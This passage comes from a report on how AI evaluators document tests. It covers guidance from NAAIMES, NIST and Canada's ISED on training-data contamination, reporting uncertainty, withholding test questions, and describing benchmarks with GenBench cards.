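NAAIMES has much less guidance on training data. It recommends that evaluators consider the risk of contamination and notes that models may also do better if they have trained on a benchmark's format, but it doesn't recommend describing other ways the test differs from the training data. A second NIST draft might eventually make such descriptions easier to write. According to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*, the draft contains templates for public documentation of datasets and models, and NIST invited comments on it until 16 September 2026. If developers used the dataset template for their training data, outsiders could compare a test with that documentation.

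*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), covers all kinds of evaluation. It recommends reporting a test's purpose, method, model settings and limitations, and any conflict of interest. It also shows why uncertainty matters. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

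ISED also advises evaluators to keep some test questions secret to limit contamination. Because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, ISED concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially. They can still publish how they created and checked the questions, perhaps with a few invented examples. A GenBench card would fit well into this description because its marks don't reveal the questions. But outsiders would have to trust the evaluators' marks, since they couldn't compare the test with training data.
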